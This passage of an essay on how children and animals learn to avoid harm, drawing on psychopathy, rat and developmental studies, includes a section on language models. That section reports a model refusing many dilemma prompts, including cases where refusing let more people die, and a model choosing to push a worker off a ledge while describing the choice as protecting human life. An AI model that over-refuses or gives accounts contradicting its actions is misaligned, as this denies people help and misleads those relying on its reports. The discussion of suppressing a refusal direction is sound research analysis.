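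Other tests of moral judgement give a similar result. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. The correlation between psychopathy and unusual judgement was 0.16 for dilemmas about harming one person to save several, and 0.10 for tests of moral reasoning, so psychopathy accounts for less than 3% of the differences between people. Neither kind of test measures whether people think it is wrong to hurt someone for fun or profit, so both bear only indirectly on harm avoidance. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* is more relevant. People with high psychopathy scores judged physical harm much as others did, but they saw no moral difference between threatening someone and doing something neutral, so they seem not to have recognised fear alone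 as a harm.

Newer work questions whether psychopathic people lack empathy. Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster?* summarises a review by Larsen and colleagues (2025) of 66 studies, covering 5,711 people assessed with the standard psychopathy checklist. Of the 1,672 results, 89% showed no significant link between psychopathy and empathy. The remaining 11% is about twice what chance alone would produce, but the reviewers attribute much of this to flexible analysis, and the studies with the most statistical power found fewer links. The count is a crude measure, because more than a third of the studies did not report their statistics fully and many relied on people's descriptions of their own empathy, which a callous person can easily exaggerate.

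The case for a deficit is stronger in children. Those with psychopathic traits have more trouble than other children recognising distress, especially fear. Blair also cites research finding that children whose parents encourage empathy are less likely to behave antisocially, unless they have the emotional problems typical of psychopathy.

Psychopathic adults seem mostly to know that hurting people is wrong. If they do feel others' distress, Blair was wrong about psychopathy. If they don't, they have learned that harm is wrong from some other source, so a response to distress is not necessary for knowing it. Cima and colleagues (2010), cited by Marshall and her co-authors, concluded that psychopathic people know right from wrong but do not care. Psychopathic offenders do not refute the motivation claim, but many have hurt a lot of people and still do not refrain, so causing harm is clearly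 not sufficient for learning to avoid it.

### Whether a learner must have been hurt

Someone who thinks learners must cause harm before they can learn to avoid it could fall back on the weaker claim that learners must at least have been hurt themselves, because otherwise they would not know what a cry means. This claim is easier to accept because it requires harm only to the learner.

A few people are born unable to feel pain. Danziger and colleagues scanned the brains of people with this condition while they looked at pictures of others in painful situations. *Walking a fine line*, a review of empathy in doctors, reports that the insula and part of the cingulate cortex, which respond to others' pain in most people, responded in these patients too. Patients who scored higher on a questionnaire about emotional empathy showed more activity in related areas. According to *Pain suffering and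 the self*, such patients feel distress when they see images of bodily damage.

The patients may come to feel this distress in a different way. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* notes that they also used additional regions at the front of the brain, which suggests that they work out what the other person is going through. The insula and cingulate may also respond to anything important, not just to pain. Although the patients have never felt pain, they have presumably been frightened, lonely and sad. Their case shows that people can respond to a kind of suffering they have never had, but it doesn't show that someone who had never suffered at all could do so.

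A person's own pain seems to strengthen their response to pain in others. As its title indicates, the hypnosis experiment found weaker brain responses to others' pain when hypnosis had dulled the participants' own pain. Aftermath's *Psychopathy, pain tolerance, and empathy for others in pain* (2026) describes a review linking psychopathic traits to higher pain tolerance and weaker brain responses to others' pain.

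Experiments on rats allow a more direct comparison, because researchers can decide which animals get hurt. In *Harm to Others Acts as a Negative Reinforcer in Rats* (Hernandez-Lallement, Attah and colleagues, 2020), a rat could press either of two levers for a sugar pellet. Once it showed a preference, the researchers wired the preferred lever to give a one-second shock to the feet of a rat in the next compartment. They counted how many rats switched significantly to the other lever over three days. Most groups had received four such shocks themselves beforehand.

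| Group | Rats with levers | Had felt shocks | When the neighbour got a shock | Rats that switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 24 | Yes | When the rat pressed its preferred lever | 9 |
| No shocks to neighbour | 14 | Yes | Never | 1 |
| Unconnected shocks | 8 | Yes | At times unrelated to the rat's choice | 0 |
| Never shocked | 14 | No | When the rat pressed its preferred lever | 2 |
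| Two pellets for the harmful lever, one for the other | 7 | Yes | When the rat pressed the two-pellet lever | 3 |
| Three pellets for the harmful lever, one for the other | 11 | Yes | When the rat pressed the three-pellet lever | 0 |

In the main experiment, more than a third of the rats switched, mostly on the first day. Only two of the 14 rats that had never felt a shock switched, no more than would be expected by chance. Experience of pain therefore seems to help. However, the difference was clear only on the first day, and Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues advise caution about it. They also say the earlier shocks may simply have made the rats more fearful, so that any sign of danger put them off. They suggest testing this by frightening rats in some other way, such as making them swim, and seeing whether those rats also switch.

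Every rat in the main experiment caused harm before it avoided harm. Each day began with four trials in which the researchers offered only one lever at a time. Two of these trials offered the harmful lever, so a rat had to shock its neighbour twice before it had a free choice. In the group with unconnected shocks, the rats witnessed the same number of shocks and their neighbours showed similar distress, but none of them switched levers. Neither lever affected the shocks, so these rats had no reason to switch, and their behaviour does not show that a rat must cause harm before it can learn to avoid it. To find out whether a rat can learn as a bystander, researchers would have to let it watch another rat press the harmful lever and then give it the choice.

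It is also unclear whether the rats cared about their neighbours. Hernandez-Lallement and his co-authors suggest that the rats may have acted selfishly, to stop a reaction they found unpleasant or alarming. Rats will also change levers to avoid a loud noise or a bright light. Like the baby who stops biting to keep feeding, a rat that only wants quiet is not trying to avoid harming another.

Whatever the rats' motive, it was weak. Some gave up one pellet to spare their neighbour, but none gave up two. Habit also weakened the motive. The researchers trained another 21 rats for about 480 extra trials, until they strongly preferred one lever, and as a group these rats did not switch when that lever began to shock their neighbours. This suggests that learning from harm after the fact may come too late to stop the harmful act from becoming a habit.

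### Where witnessing stops

A child who sees one playmate bite another can learn that biting hurts, and may come to dislike the idea of biting, without biting anyone herself. But her learning is limited by what she sees and feels, and both can mislead her.

People feel more for those they like. *The Role of Sensorimotor Processes in Pain Empathy* describes an experiment in which participants received painful heat while watching an actor in pain. Watching made their own pain worse, especially if they had a positive attitude towards the actor. If children respond similarly, they will learn that it is bad to hit a friend faster than they learn that it is bad to hit a child nobody likes. A child who feels nothing for others will learn little from their distress, however often she sees it.

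Toddlers can sometimes sympathise with a victim who shows no distress. Vaish, Carpenter and Tomasello (2009) had children watch one adult take or destroy another's belongings. Although the victim showed no emotion, children as young as 18 months were concerned for her and more inclined to help her afterwards. They cannot have caught her distress, so presumably they understood that she had lost something and imagined how she felt. Blair's mechanism could not teach this, but the children still had to see the loss happen and recognise it as a loss, so a toddler who sees an adult delete someone else's files will probably notice nothing wrong.

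Delayed harm is even harder to learn to avoid from another's distress. Conditioning works best when the unpleasant event closely follows the act, and a cry usually follows a bite within a second. A slow poison in a cup of coffee may take days to make anyone ill, and by then neither the person who served it nor an onlooker will connect the illness with the coffee. In such cases, the onlooker is at no disadvantage, because the person who served the poison learns nothing from the act either.

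## The moral–conventional distinction: judging acts one has never done

A toddler who stops hitting her brother may only want to stay out of trouble, just as the nursing baby may only want to keep feeding. Her mother could find out by saying that hitting is allowed today. Psychologists have turned this idea into a standard interview, in which they ask children why an act is wrong and whether it would still be wrong if the rules changed. The interview can help test the knowledge claim because the interviewer can ask about acts the child has never done, including acts nobody has ever done.

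### Four questions about a misdeed

The psychologist Elliot Turiel developed the interview in the 1970s to challenge his teacher, Lawrence Kohlberg. Kohlberg thought that children between about two and a half and six call an act wrong only because they know people get punished for it. If he was right, young children should think hitting someone and wearing pyjamas to school are wrong in the same way. Turiel suspected that they already drew the moral–conventional distinction, which separates acts that are wrong because of their effect on others from acts that are wrong only because a rule forbids them.

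According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, Turiel took his tests from philosophers who were trying to define morality. Some of these philosophers held that a moral rule applies to everyone in similar circumstances and that no institution can cancel it. The interviewer therefore describes a misdeed and asks questions like these. Most four-year-olds give roughly the answers shown.

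| Question | Pushing a child off a swing | Wearing pyjamas to school |
|---|---|---|
| Would it be wrong if there were no rule against it? | Yes | No |
| Would it be wrong if the teacher allowed it? | Yes | No |
| Would it be wrong at a school in another country? | Yes | Not if people there do it |
| Why is it wrong? | It hurts the other child | People are supposed to dress properly for school |

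Most children answer this way by their fourth birthday, and many do so earlier. Smetana et al. (2012) say the pattern starts at age three and is more reliable at four. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science adds that three- and four-year-olds typically call hitting wrong even when an adult has permitted it. Kohlberg was therefore mistaken about young children, at least when they judge familiar misdeeds.

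Children do not always treat conventions as dependent on authority. In one experiment by Tisak and Turiel, children in the first two years of school said that wearing pyjamas to school was wrong whatever anyone in authority said about it. Hardecker et al. (2016) note in *Young children's behavioral and emotional responses to different social norms violations* that three- and four-year-olds think harmful acts deserve more punishment than breaches of convention, but Turiel's followers do not use punishment to distinguish the two kinds of act because people punish both.

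The question about permission is probably the most important one for harm avoidance. A child who refrains from hitting only because adults forbid it has no reason to refrain when an adult tells her to hit. She also has no reason to refrain when she thinks of a harmful act that no adult has forbidden.

### How children build the distinction

According to social domain theory, developed by Turiel, Larry Nucci, Judith Smetana and others, children work out the distinction for themselves because the two kinds of misdeed lead to different experiences. When one child hits another, the victim cries or complains. When a child comes to school in pyjamas, nobody cries, and the objection usually comes from an adult, who points out the rule. Researchers who recorded 98 misdeeds at four preschools concluded that the victim's reaction gives even a very young child the information she needs to see that an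 act was unjust.

Turiel illustrated the process with a child who wants a swing, pushes another child off it and hits him. A girl watching sees that the victim is in pain and connects his pain with pain she has felt. She considers why the attacker did it. She then compares what happened with what would have happened without the attack, finds the second outcome better, and concludes that people should not hit each other. The counterfactual account defines harm by the same comparison. Turiel wrote that the child can draw the conclusion "either as an observer or participant", without anyone telling her that the act was wrong. He thought that she sees what is bad about it even more vividly when she is the victim.

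If Turiel is right, the knowledge claim is false. His theory requires that somebody gets hurt, and probably that the learner has felt pain, but not that she has hurt anyone. It also allows for learning by causing harm, since the attacker is a participant too. In *Mechanisms of Moral Development*, Rottman and Young describe research in which rowdy, outgoing children understood some moral ideas unusually early, possibly because they were more aggressive and so had more experience of hurting people. But outgoing children also have more of every other kind of social experience. Rottman and Young add that aggressive children have no consistent advantage, and that empathy and taking the victim's point of view also help.

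Children respond differently to moral and conventional transgressions even when they only watch them. In *Young Children and Adults Show Differential Arousal to Moral and Conventional Transgressions*, Yucel, Hepach and Vaish (2020) showed videos to 32 three-year-olds, 34 four-year-olds and 64 undergraduates. Some saw a person destroy someone else's artwork, and others saw a person play a game the wrong way. At every age, viewers' pupils, which widen with arousal, responded differently to the two videos, and viewers paid particular attention to the victim of the destruction. This fits Turiel's idea that an onlooker can pick up the relevant information, although a difference in arousal does not show that viewers judged the act to be wrong.

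The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out a gap in Turiel's account. "People ought not to hit each other" does not follow logically from "it would be better if he were not hurt". Turiel also does not explain why the child prefers the outcome in which the victim is unharmed, or how she knows which motives would excuse the attacker. She must be drawing on something besides what she sees.

The philosopher Shaun Nichols thinks that children learn nearly all rules from other people, and treat some of them as special because breaking them arouses strong feelings. If so, rules against disgusting acts should seem as independent of authority as rules against harm. Nichols asked people about a dinner guest who spits in his own glass of water before drinking it, and they tended to say this would be wrong even if the hosts had allowed it. But when Royzman, Leeman and Baron repeated the experiment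 and asked whether the spitting had negatively affected anyone, 71% said it had affected the other guests. Those who saw harm were also more likely to object after the hosts had given permission. Royzman and his co-authors think that humans may have an inborn prohibition on harming others, which gives special force to any rule about harm that they learn later.

The dispute matters less for the knowledge claim than it may seem, because children could bring reasoning, feeling or an inborn prohibition to what they see without ever having hurt somebody.

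### Acts that are new to the child

Interviews about hitting cannot directly test the knowledge claim, because nearly every three-year-old has hit someone. Researchers have therefore invented acts that the children cannot have done before.

Smetana published the first of these experiments in 1985. She told preschoolers about an unfamiliar act that made somebody cry and showed them a picture of the crying victim, and they judged the act to be morally wrong. They mostly did not judge an unfamiliar act to be morally wrong when she said it was against the rules but upset nobody. The children had never done either act, so they cannot have learned about it by doing it. The second result also shows that they were not simply condemning whatever adults prohibit. They could still have been following a crude rule that anything followed by crying is bad, by which giving a child an injection would also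 be wrong.

Zelazo, Helwig and Lau (1996) later reversed the effects of acts the children knew. For *Intention, Act, and Outcome in Behavioral Prediction and Moral Judgment*, they interviewed 72 children aged three to five and 24 undergraduates. Some heard about an unusual animal that feels pain when petted and pleasure when hit. At every age, most participants judged whether an act was acceptable solely by its outcome. They thought it was wrong to pet the animal if that hurt it, and acceptable to hit the animal if that pleased it.

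By the age of three, a child has seen many people cry after someone hit them, and has probably heard "no" just as often, while petting has mostly gone well. If her judgement were only an aversion built up from these experiences, as in Blair's theory of conditioning, she would have condemned hitting the animal and approved of petting it. Instead, the children used a concept of harm that they could separate from any particular act and apply in a world where acts no longer had their usual effects. Someone who learns for the first time that a colourless liquid is poisonous does something similar.

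The three-year-olds were poor at using a person's intention to predict what that person would do to the unusual animal. When they assigned punishment, many considered only the intention or only the outcome, whereas older participants more often punished people only when both were bad. Young children may therefore recognise a harmful act before they can say much about the person who does it.

Nobes, Panagiotaki and Bartholomew (2016) used stories from this experiment and a later one with 169 people, who were children aged four to eight and adults. The stories were about people who caused harm by accident or tried to cause it and failed. The researchers closely replicated the original results when they asked the original question about how acceptable the act was. They also examined how much the wording of the question matters. A child who hears "Is it OK to do that?" may think the interviewer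 is asking about the result. For harm avoidance, though, a learner first needs to judge by the result, since an accident can hurt someone as badly as an attack.

In 2022, researchers extended the method by showing children the new acts instead of only describing them. Preschoolers and adults watched a video of an unfamiliar, prohibited act that either caused a person pain or caused a box to make a sound. A puppet then did the same thing in front of them. Participants quickly came to distinguish the two acts in their judgements, their reasons and their behaviour. Both acts were prohibited and both had a noticeable effect, so neither feature can explain the difference. Some puppets had watched the video with the children and others had not, but the children did not reliably take into account what the puppet knew.

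Together these experiments refute the simple form of the knowledge claim, that a learner cannot know an act is harmful until she has done it. The children needed only to see or hear about one instance. A defender of the claim can still argue that the learner must first have done something similar. Every child was at least three and had presumably made someone cry before, so perhaps the children could recognise harm in a new act only because their own earlier acts had taught them what crying means.

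A defender who gives this reply concedes a lot, because the only obvious similarity between petting this animal and hitting is that both hurt. The defender therefore has to count any harmful act as similar to any other. The defender also needs some reason to think that the child learned about crying from her own hitting, given that she had cried since birth and had heard other children cry for nearly as long.

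The experiments provide less evidence for the motivation claim, because most of them measured what children said about somebody else's act, not whether the children themselves refrained from harm. To test restraint, researchers could show children a new act that hurts someone, offer them a toy for doing it themselves, and count how many refuse.

### Whipped sailors and forbidden fish

Some critics of social domain theory's moral–conventional distinction argue that people do not always treat harmful acts in the way Turiel describes, while others argue that people treat many harmless acts that way too.

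Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007), in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, noticed that almost all the harmful acts in the research were schoolyard acts, such as pulling hair. Blair had asked even imprisoned murderers about acts of this sort. Kelly and his colleagues presented harsher cases to 1,635 adults in an online survey. In one pair of stories, a ship's officer gives a sailor five lashes for being drunk on duty. One story is set 300 years ago, when whipping was legal and almost everyone approved of it, and the other is set in 2004. In another story, a teacher spanks a pupil.

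If harm is wrong everywhere and whatever the authorities say, it should not matter when the harm happened or whether anyone permitted it. But Rottman and Young report that people found the whipping more acceptable when it was set in the past, and the spanking more acceptable when the school's principal allowed it. Other researchers have disputed the methods and the analysis, and the question is still open according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Defenders of the distinction also point out that a general tendency can have exceptions.

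Turiel had made a narrower claim. He and his colleagues described their standard cases as acts that involve harm, unfairness or violations of rights "in the absence of strong conflicting concerns". An officer who whips a drunken lookout also aims to keep the ship safe, and people in 1700 may have thought nothing else would work. Rottman and Young cite a study by Piazza, Sousa and Holbrook in which people relied more on rules to judge whether a harmful act was wrong when the act also brought benefits. The people in the survey may therefore have recognised the sailor's pain but thought something else outweighed it.

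Rhodes and Chalik found that children aged three to nine did not regard hurting someone's feelings as wrong in itself when the victim belonged to another group. This finding is harder to explain away because the children had no competing benefit to consider. They could presumably recognise the harm, but they did not treat it as a reason against the act unless a rule prohibited it.

The best-known evidence for the opposite criticism comes from Richard Shweder and his colleagues, who compared devout Hindus living near a temple in Bhubaneswar, India, with Christians and Jews in Chicago. Both groups thought it morally wrong to kick a sleeping dog. The Indian participants also thought it seriously wrong for a widow to eat fish two or three times a week, and for a son to have a haircut and eat chicken the day after his father's death, but the Americans saw nothing wrong with either. Shweder concluded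 that much of what Turiel would call convention is morality in India.

Turiel and his co-authors replied that the two groups disagreed about facts. The Indian participants believed that if the son ate chicken, his father's soul would not receive salvation. They also believed that fish would arouse the widow's sexual appetite and might lead her to offend her dead husband's spirit, which would cause great suffering. If these beliefs were true, both acts would be harmful. No participant can have seen a soul lose its salvation, so they must have learned about this harm from what others told them.

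The psychologist Jonathan Haidt then tried to find acts that people would condemn while admitting that nobody was hurt, such as a family eating its dog after a car killed it. He asked participants in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities whether anyone was harmed. Many people still condemned the acts as moral wrongs. Poorer people did so more often than richer people in all three cities, and wealth made a bigger difference than location. Domain theorists object that Haidt left out the question about authority and asked whether the person should be stopped or punished, which they do not accept as a test. But Berniūnas and his colleagues have since run two studies that asked about harm and kept close to Turiel's questions. Their participants also judged many acts they had called harmless to be moral wrongs.

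Turiel may well have been wrong, then, to limit morality to harm, justice and rights. Rottman and Kelemen (2012) accept that children can plausibly learn that an act is wrong from seeing a victim suffer, but argue that this cannot explain how children come to condemn acts with no visible victim.

None of this supports the knowledge claim, because learning harm avoidance requires only a usable concept of harm, not a sharp boundary between morality and convention. With that concept, a learner can recognise that a new act would make someone worse off and count that as a reason against it. People who condemn eating fish as well as kicking dogs have such a concept, and so do people who think that whipping was once excusable. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, citing a 2026 study by Yazdi and colleagues, reports that most children everywhere think unprovoked violence is wrong but differ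 over whether a person may use force to defend their honour or because an authority ordered it.

The exceptions matter more for restraint. Someone who drops their objection to spanking once the principal approves it still knows that spanking hurts, but will not reliably refrain from it, because permission is enough to make them set that knowledge aside.

### Effect or resemblance in language models

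As with the toddler who stops hitting, it is unclear why a chatbot declines to help with a poisoning. It may decline because someone would die, or because the request resembles those its trainers taught it to refuse.

Singh, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *CORDA*, tested how ten language models choose between harms. The models had about 4 to 26 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), far fewer than the leading systems. Each of 90 dilemmas listed the possible actions and their consequences. The researchers gave the models either no guidance or a ranking of priorities to follow, such as minimising harm to humans first, then animals, then robots. Without guidance, nine of the ten models behaved most like someone who puts avoiding direct physical harm to a person above reducing total harm.

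In four of the dilemmas, the model could sacrifice one person to save five. All ten models pulled a lever to divert a runaway trolley in more than 90% of runs. Nine of them mostly did nothing when saving the five meant pushing a bystander in front of the trolley, even when their instructions required them to push. They were even less willing to throw someone out of an overcrowded lifeboat or to kill a healthy patient for his organs.

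The models do well when judged by Turiel's question about permission. Most of them would not push the bystander even when the person giving the instructions ranked saving lives first, just as four-year-olds say that hitting is wrong even if the teacher allows it. But a model that had only learned to avoid violent-sounding answers would also pass. Researchers can rule out this kind of explanation in children by asking for their reasons and by changing the effect of the act.

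The reasons models give for their choices are weak evidence that they understand why an act is wrong. In one dilemma, a fire threatened a maintenance worker and four prototype robots, and the instructions put human safety above the robots. The answer from the model Command-R 7B was to push the worker off a ledge to save the robots, on the grounds that they could help in future rescues. Yet its explanation included the claim that "this action prioritises human life over robot destruction". A child who defended a shove with a reason that contradicted it would not convince anyone that she understood why the shove was wrong.

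Singh and colleagues think that the models have learned to avoid answers that resemble harm, because fine-tuning on human feedback gave such answers low scores. The four dilemmas partly support this. The models treat the lever and the push differently, so they must be responding to something about the act itself and not only to how many people die. Their refusals are further evidence. One model, gpt-oss-20b, refused to answer 19% of all prompts and 28.9% of the medical ones. Refusing did not protect anyone, because the researchers counted it as doing nothing, which in many of the dilemmas let more people die.

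But most adults also distinguish between the lever and the push, and Rottman and Young cite an experiment in which children aged three to five did so in versions of the dilemmas suited to their age. Psychologists take this as a sign that people care about how a harm comes about as well as how large it is, not that they lack a concept of harm. The models could have picked up the same attitude from human writing, which often discusses trolley dilemmas. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the training data may have included such cases, which is partly why they also used other kinds of dilemma. They tested only fine-tuned models, so their results cannot show that fine-tuning produced the pattern. To show that, they would have to compare each model with its version from before fine-tuning.

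The models also had trouble acting on an explicit ranking. In 14% to 27.4% of cases, depending on the model, the model chose the wrong action without guidance and did so again when given the ranking. Some of these errors may come from the wording of the instructions or from difficulty comparing numbers. Larger models may make fewer of them.

The experiment with the unusual animal suggests a more direct test. Researchers could write pairs of requests whose wording doesn't match their effect. "How do I kill a frozen program?" sounds violent but harms nobody. Asking which of an elderly relative's pills someone could double without her noticing sounds mild, but the answer could be deadly. A model that only recognises requests that resemble forbidden ones should tend to refuse the first and answer the second, while a model with a usable concept of harm should do the reverse. The three-year-olds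 also judged by effect when they approved of hitting an animal that enjoyed it.

Researchers can also look inside a model, which they cannot easily do with a child. Singh and colleagues cite Arditi and others (2024), who found that refusal in language models depends on a single direction, a particular pattern in the model's internal activity. If refusing has its own pattern, researchers can suppress it and then ask the model whether a request is harmful. If the model now helps with the request but still answers correctly, it has lost only its restraint and not its knowledge of the harm. If its answers about harm also became unreliable, that would suggest it never had much more than a habit of refusing.

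## Testimony: being told that an act is harmful

An adult told the three-year-olds that petting the unusual animal hurt it, and they thought petting it was wrong even though they had never seen it in pain. Much of what people know about harm comes from testimony, including nearly everything the woman making coffee knows about poison. If children can learn from testimony that an act is harmful, the knowledge claim is false for anyone who understands language. But people can also learn false things from testimony, so it matters how children respond to false claims about harm as well as true ones.

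### Rules, harms and reasons

Suppose a nine-year-old boy helps look after his baby sister. His mother might say "No honey for the baby", which only forbids the act. She might say that honey can make babies very ill, which tells him what harm the act can do. She might also tell him why that harm should matter to him, for instance because his sister would be frightened and unable to tell anyone what was wrong.

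If his grandmother then says that honey is allowed today, the rule alone gives him no reason to refuse her. He has a reason if he knows that honey makes babies ill and cares what happens to his sister. The appeal to his sister's fear is meant for a boy who does not yet care enough about her. Parents often say several of these things at once, as when a mother tells her son not to hit his brother because it hurts.

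### Harms that are rare, slow or fatal

Rottman, Young and Kelemen, in *The Impact of Testimony on Children’s Moralization of Novel Actions* (2017), point out that learning from one's own experience often has serious drawbacks and is sometimes impossible, so people learn from what others tell them instead. One example is the danger of giving honey to babies. Honey sometimes contains spores of the bacterium that causes botulism, an illness that can stop a baby breathing.

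The boy would learn hardly anything by giving his baby sister honey to test his mother's warning, whereas a child who bites someone quickly finds out that biting hurts. Most honey does no harm, so his sister would probably enjoy it, and he would conclude that his mother was wrong. If she did fall ill, the first signs would usually appear days or weeks later, when he would have no reason to think of the honey. If she died, the lesson would come too late to help her.

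Doctors linked honey to botulism by studying babies who had fallen ill, so the knowledge did depend on harm. But because the doctors told other people, millions of parents could learn from those few cases without making their own babies ill.

### New beliefs about harmless acts

Rottman and colleagues wanted to test whether talk alone can give children a new moral belief, so they needed acts that were new to the children and did not visibly hurt anyone. They showed 120 seven-year-olds pictures of aliens on a made-up planet doing 12 strange things, such as covering their heads with sticks or sprinkling blue water into a big puddle. The children said whether each act was wrong or OK.

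A control group heard only a short description of each act. Other children also heard an adult call the act disgusting and gross, or angering and irritating. The remaining children heard only the description, in a room that smelled bad because the researchers had emptied fart spray into the bin. An earlier experiment by Rottman and Kelemen had combined the word "disgusting" with a bad smell, so nobody could tell which had made children condemn the aliens.

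In a second study, 30 other seven-year-olds heard principles instead of emotional words. An adult said that each act hurt others, was unfair to others, hurt the aliens who did it, or was weird and went against how things are supposed to be. About three months later, 28 of these children came back and judged the same pictures for a new experimenter, who gave no opinion.

| What the children experienced | Children | Odds of calling an act wrong, compared with the control group | 95% confidence interval |
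|---|---|---|---|
| A bad smell | 30 | 1.86 times | 0.77 to 4.47 |
| An adult calling the acts disgusting | 30 | 2.92 times | 1.21 to 7.02 |
| An adult calling the acts angering | 30 | 3.05 times | 1.27 to 7.31 |
| An adult giving principles, about three months earlier | 28 | 2.42 times | 1.09 to 5.36 |

If a child in the control group had a one-in-four chance of calling an act wrong, tripling the odds would raise it to one in two. A few unkind words were therefore enough to change many judgements. The smell had no clear effect, and children who found the smell worse were no more likely to condemn the aliens. But the confidence intervals are wide and overlap, so the experiment does not establish that the words had a greater effect than the smell.

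Principles seem to have been the most effective. Right after hearing them, children condemned about seven of the 12 acts, compared with about four and a half after the emotional words. Claims that an act affected others worked better than claims that it was weird or hurt only the aliens who did it.

After three months, the children who had heard principles still condemned just over four of the acts. Rottman and colleagues urge caution about this result because they compared these children with the control group from the first study, not with children from the same study. They also found that the children's explanations no longer matched what the adult had told them, so some children seem to have still judged the acts wrong after forgetting the reason they were given.

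Children were about as likely to condemn an act whether or not the reason the adults gave fit the act. For half of the acts, the researchers chose a reason that fit, and for the other half they chose one that did not, such as "It really hurts others when Kulvaws paint their faces white." The researchers acknowledge that children may expect strange things to be true on a strange planet. Children might be more likely to question how face paint could hurt anybody if the claim were about people on Earth.

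When children who had heard an act called disgusting explained why it was wrong, they mentioned disgust only 6% of the time. Across all the groups in the first study, about half of the explanations were that the act hurt others, treated them unfairly or got in their way. The mix of explanations was similar in every group, which Rottman and colleagues take as a sign that children judged first and made up a reason afterwards.

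That does not quite follow, because the researchers compared explanations only for acts that children had called wrong. If hearing that an act is gross leads children to imagine a victim, more of them will call the act wrong, but the mix of reasons can stay the same. On either reading, a child may say that an act hurts people when nobody has shown or told her that it does. This makes one of the questions in Turiel's interview less informative, since children may say "it hurts someone" about anything they think is wrong.

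### Changing a view the child already holds

*The moral, or the story?* (Rottman, Zizik and colleagues, 2020) tested whether adults could change opinions children already held about sharing, whereas seven-year-olds have no settled opinion about aliens with sticks on their heads. Children aged six to eight divided eight prizes between two absent children, one of whom had finished a quarter of a task and the other three quarters. Nearly all of them either split the prizes equally or gave more to the child who had done more. An adult then argued for whichever principle the child had not used, and a different adult ran a similar task to see whether the child switched.

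| What the children heard | Children | Share who switched |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about beavers | 32 | 22% |
| A story about beavers who change how they share wood | 70 | 23% |
| A 59-word statement about the two children | 101 | 67% |
| A story or video about sharing prizes in an art class | 77 | 47% |

The beaver story made no more difference than the facts about beavers. The children had understood it, since 77% agreed with its moral when the researchers asked how beavers should share wood, but they did not apply the moral to children and prizes. The art class, by contrast, closely resembled the task, and the story and the video about it worked about equally well. Of the 68 children who came back about three weeks later, 59% had switched.

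A parent who wants a child to stop biting should therefore probably talk about biting rather than rely on a fable about a fox. The failure of the beaver story also suggests a risk with testimony in general, that a child can understand that an act is harmful in the case an adult describes and still not recognise the next case.

The plain statement persuaded 81% of the children who had rewarded work to share equally, and 61% of those who had shared equally to reward work. Both principles are reasonable, so none of these children came to believe something false, but many evidently accepted whichever principle the adult recommended. They also had nothing to lose by switching, since the prizes were for somebody else.

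### Talking children out of a correct judgement

Adults can also weaken a child's objection to an act that does hurt someone. Han and Harris (2017), in *The Role of Adult Testimony in Children’s Moral Decision Making*, asked 124 children aged three to five about unfamiliar moral transgressions. The children judged these correctly on their own, but hearing one or three adults contradict them affected the judgments of children of all ages.

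In *Trust and Skepticism*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Minnesota, Li (2022) examined which kinds of argument have this effect. Li told 379 Chinese and American children of the same ages about a child who "mibs" another child and makes him cry. The children then watched a video of a woman talking about the story. In one version, she said mibbing was good because the child who did it could play with a new toy. In another, she said it was good because she got to decide whether it was. In the control version, she only repeated facts from the story.

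Children called the act bad 88% of the time in the control version, 57% after the woman appealed to her authority, and 48% after she mentioned the toy. Li also tested 180 adults, who called the act bad at least 94% of the time in every version.

The children's answers probably reflected more than politeness. Those who had heard either argument were also more lenient about mibbing in a playground, and they passed this view on to a puppet that asked them about mibbing. After the argument about the toy, children still matched the word to a picture of a misdeed, such as snatching a toy, in 63% of cases, so most had not decided that mibbing must be something nice. In at least roughly one case in seven, then, a child matched the word to a misdeed and still called mibbing good. These children seem to have recognised the harm but accepted the woman's view that it did not count against the act.

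Adults can thus teach a child to condemn a harmful act without anyone getting hurt, but they can teach her to condemn a harmless act just as well, and they can also teach her to excuse a harmful one. A child who never paints her face because she was taught that it is wrong loses little, but people who learn to condemn a harmless act usually go on to condemn those who do it. Rottman and colleagues mention homosexuality and polytheism as examples of acts that some people treat as moral wrongs although they have no apparent victim. Learning to despise gay people will probably lead a child to hurt them.

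### How a child can check what she hears

A child's best protection against false testimony is what she already knows. Li cites an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which American preschoolers saw other children raise their hands to say that hitting was good. Only 20% went along with this even once in four trials. Much of the difference from the mibbing result is probably because children are already familiar with hitting, although the children in Kim's experiment were also resisting other children rather than an adult. Children most need testimony about unfamiliar acts, but adults can also mislead them most easily about those acts.

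She can also consider who is speaking. According to Li, preschoolers decide whose information to trust by how well or badly people behave, and they prefer moral advice from helpful people. This protects them better against liars than against well-meaning people who are mistaken. Shweder's Indian participants, for example, presumably learned about widows and fish from relatives who loved them. Asking more people may not help, because children sometimes give a moral claim no more weight when several adults make it than when one does.

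Children get better at judging the argument itself. By age five, American children in Li's experiment no longer gave clearly more lenient ratings when the woman said that she got to decide, which is not a real reason. Chinese five-year-olds were less swayed by this claim than by the argument about the toy. But the argument about the toy still swayed five-year-olds in both countries, even though it is a bad reason that ignores the victim. Parents may not give children much practice at judging moral arguments. Research by Luce and colleagues, which Rottman and colleagues cite, found that parents appeal to evidence less when they talk to children about moral issues than when they talk about science.

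Unlike a rule or an insult, a claim about harm implies a victim, which gives a child something to check. A child who hears that face paint hurts others can ask who gets hurt and how, and can look for somebody in pain. She has no similar way to check that face paint is gross. But looking doesn't help with honey, because the harm is rare and slow. The boy has to trust his mother, who trusts her doctor, who trusts the researchers who studied the sick babies.

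### The dispute over moral testimony

Some philosophers think that people should not take their moral beliefs from others, even when those others are right. Li calls these philosophers pessimists about moral testimony and counts Robert Hopkins and Alison Hills among them. They accept testimony as a good source of ordinary factual beliefs. Their main argument against moral testimony is as follows.

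1. A good moral agent must understand why an act is wrong, and not just believe that it is.
2. To understand why an act is wrong, a person must grasp the reasons well enough to judge other cases.
3. Someone who believes that an act is wrong only because another person said so has not grasped the reasons.
4. So a good moral agent needs more than moral testimony.

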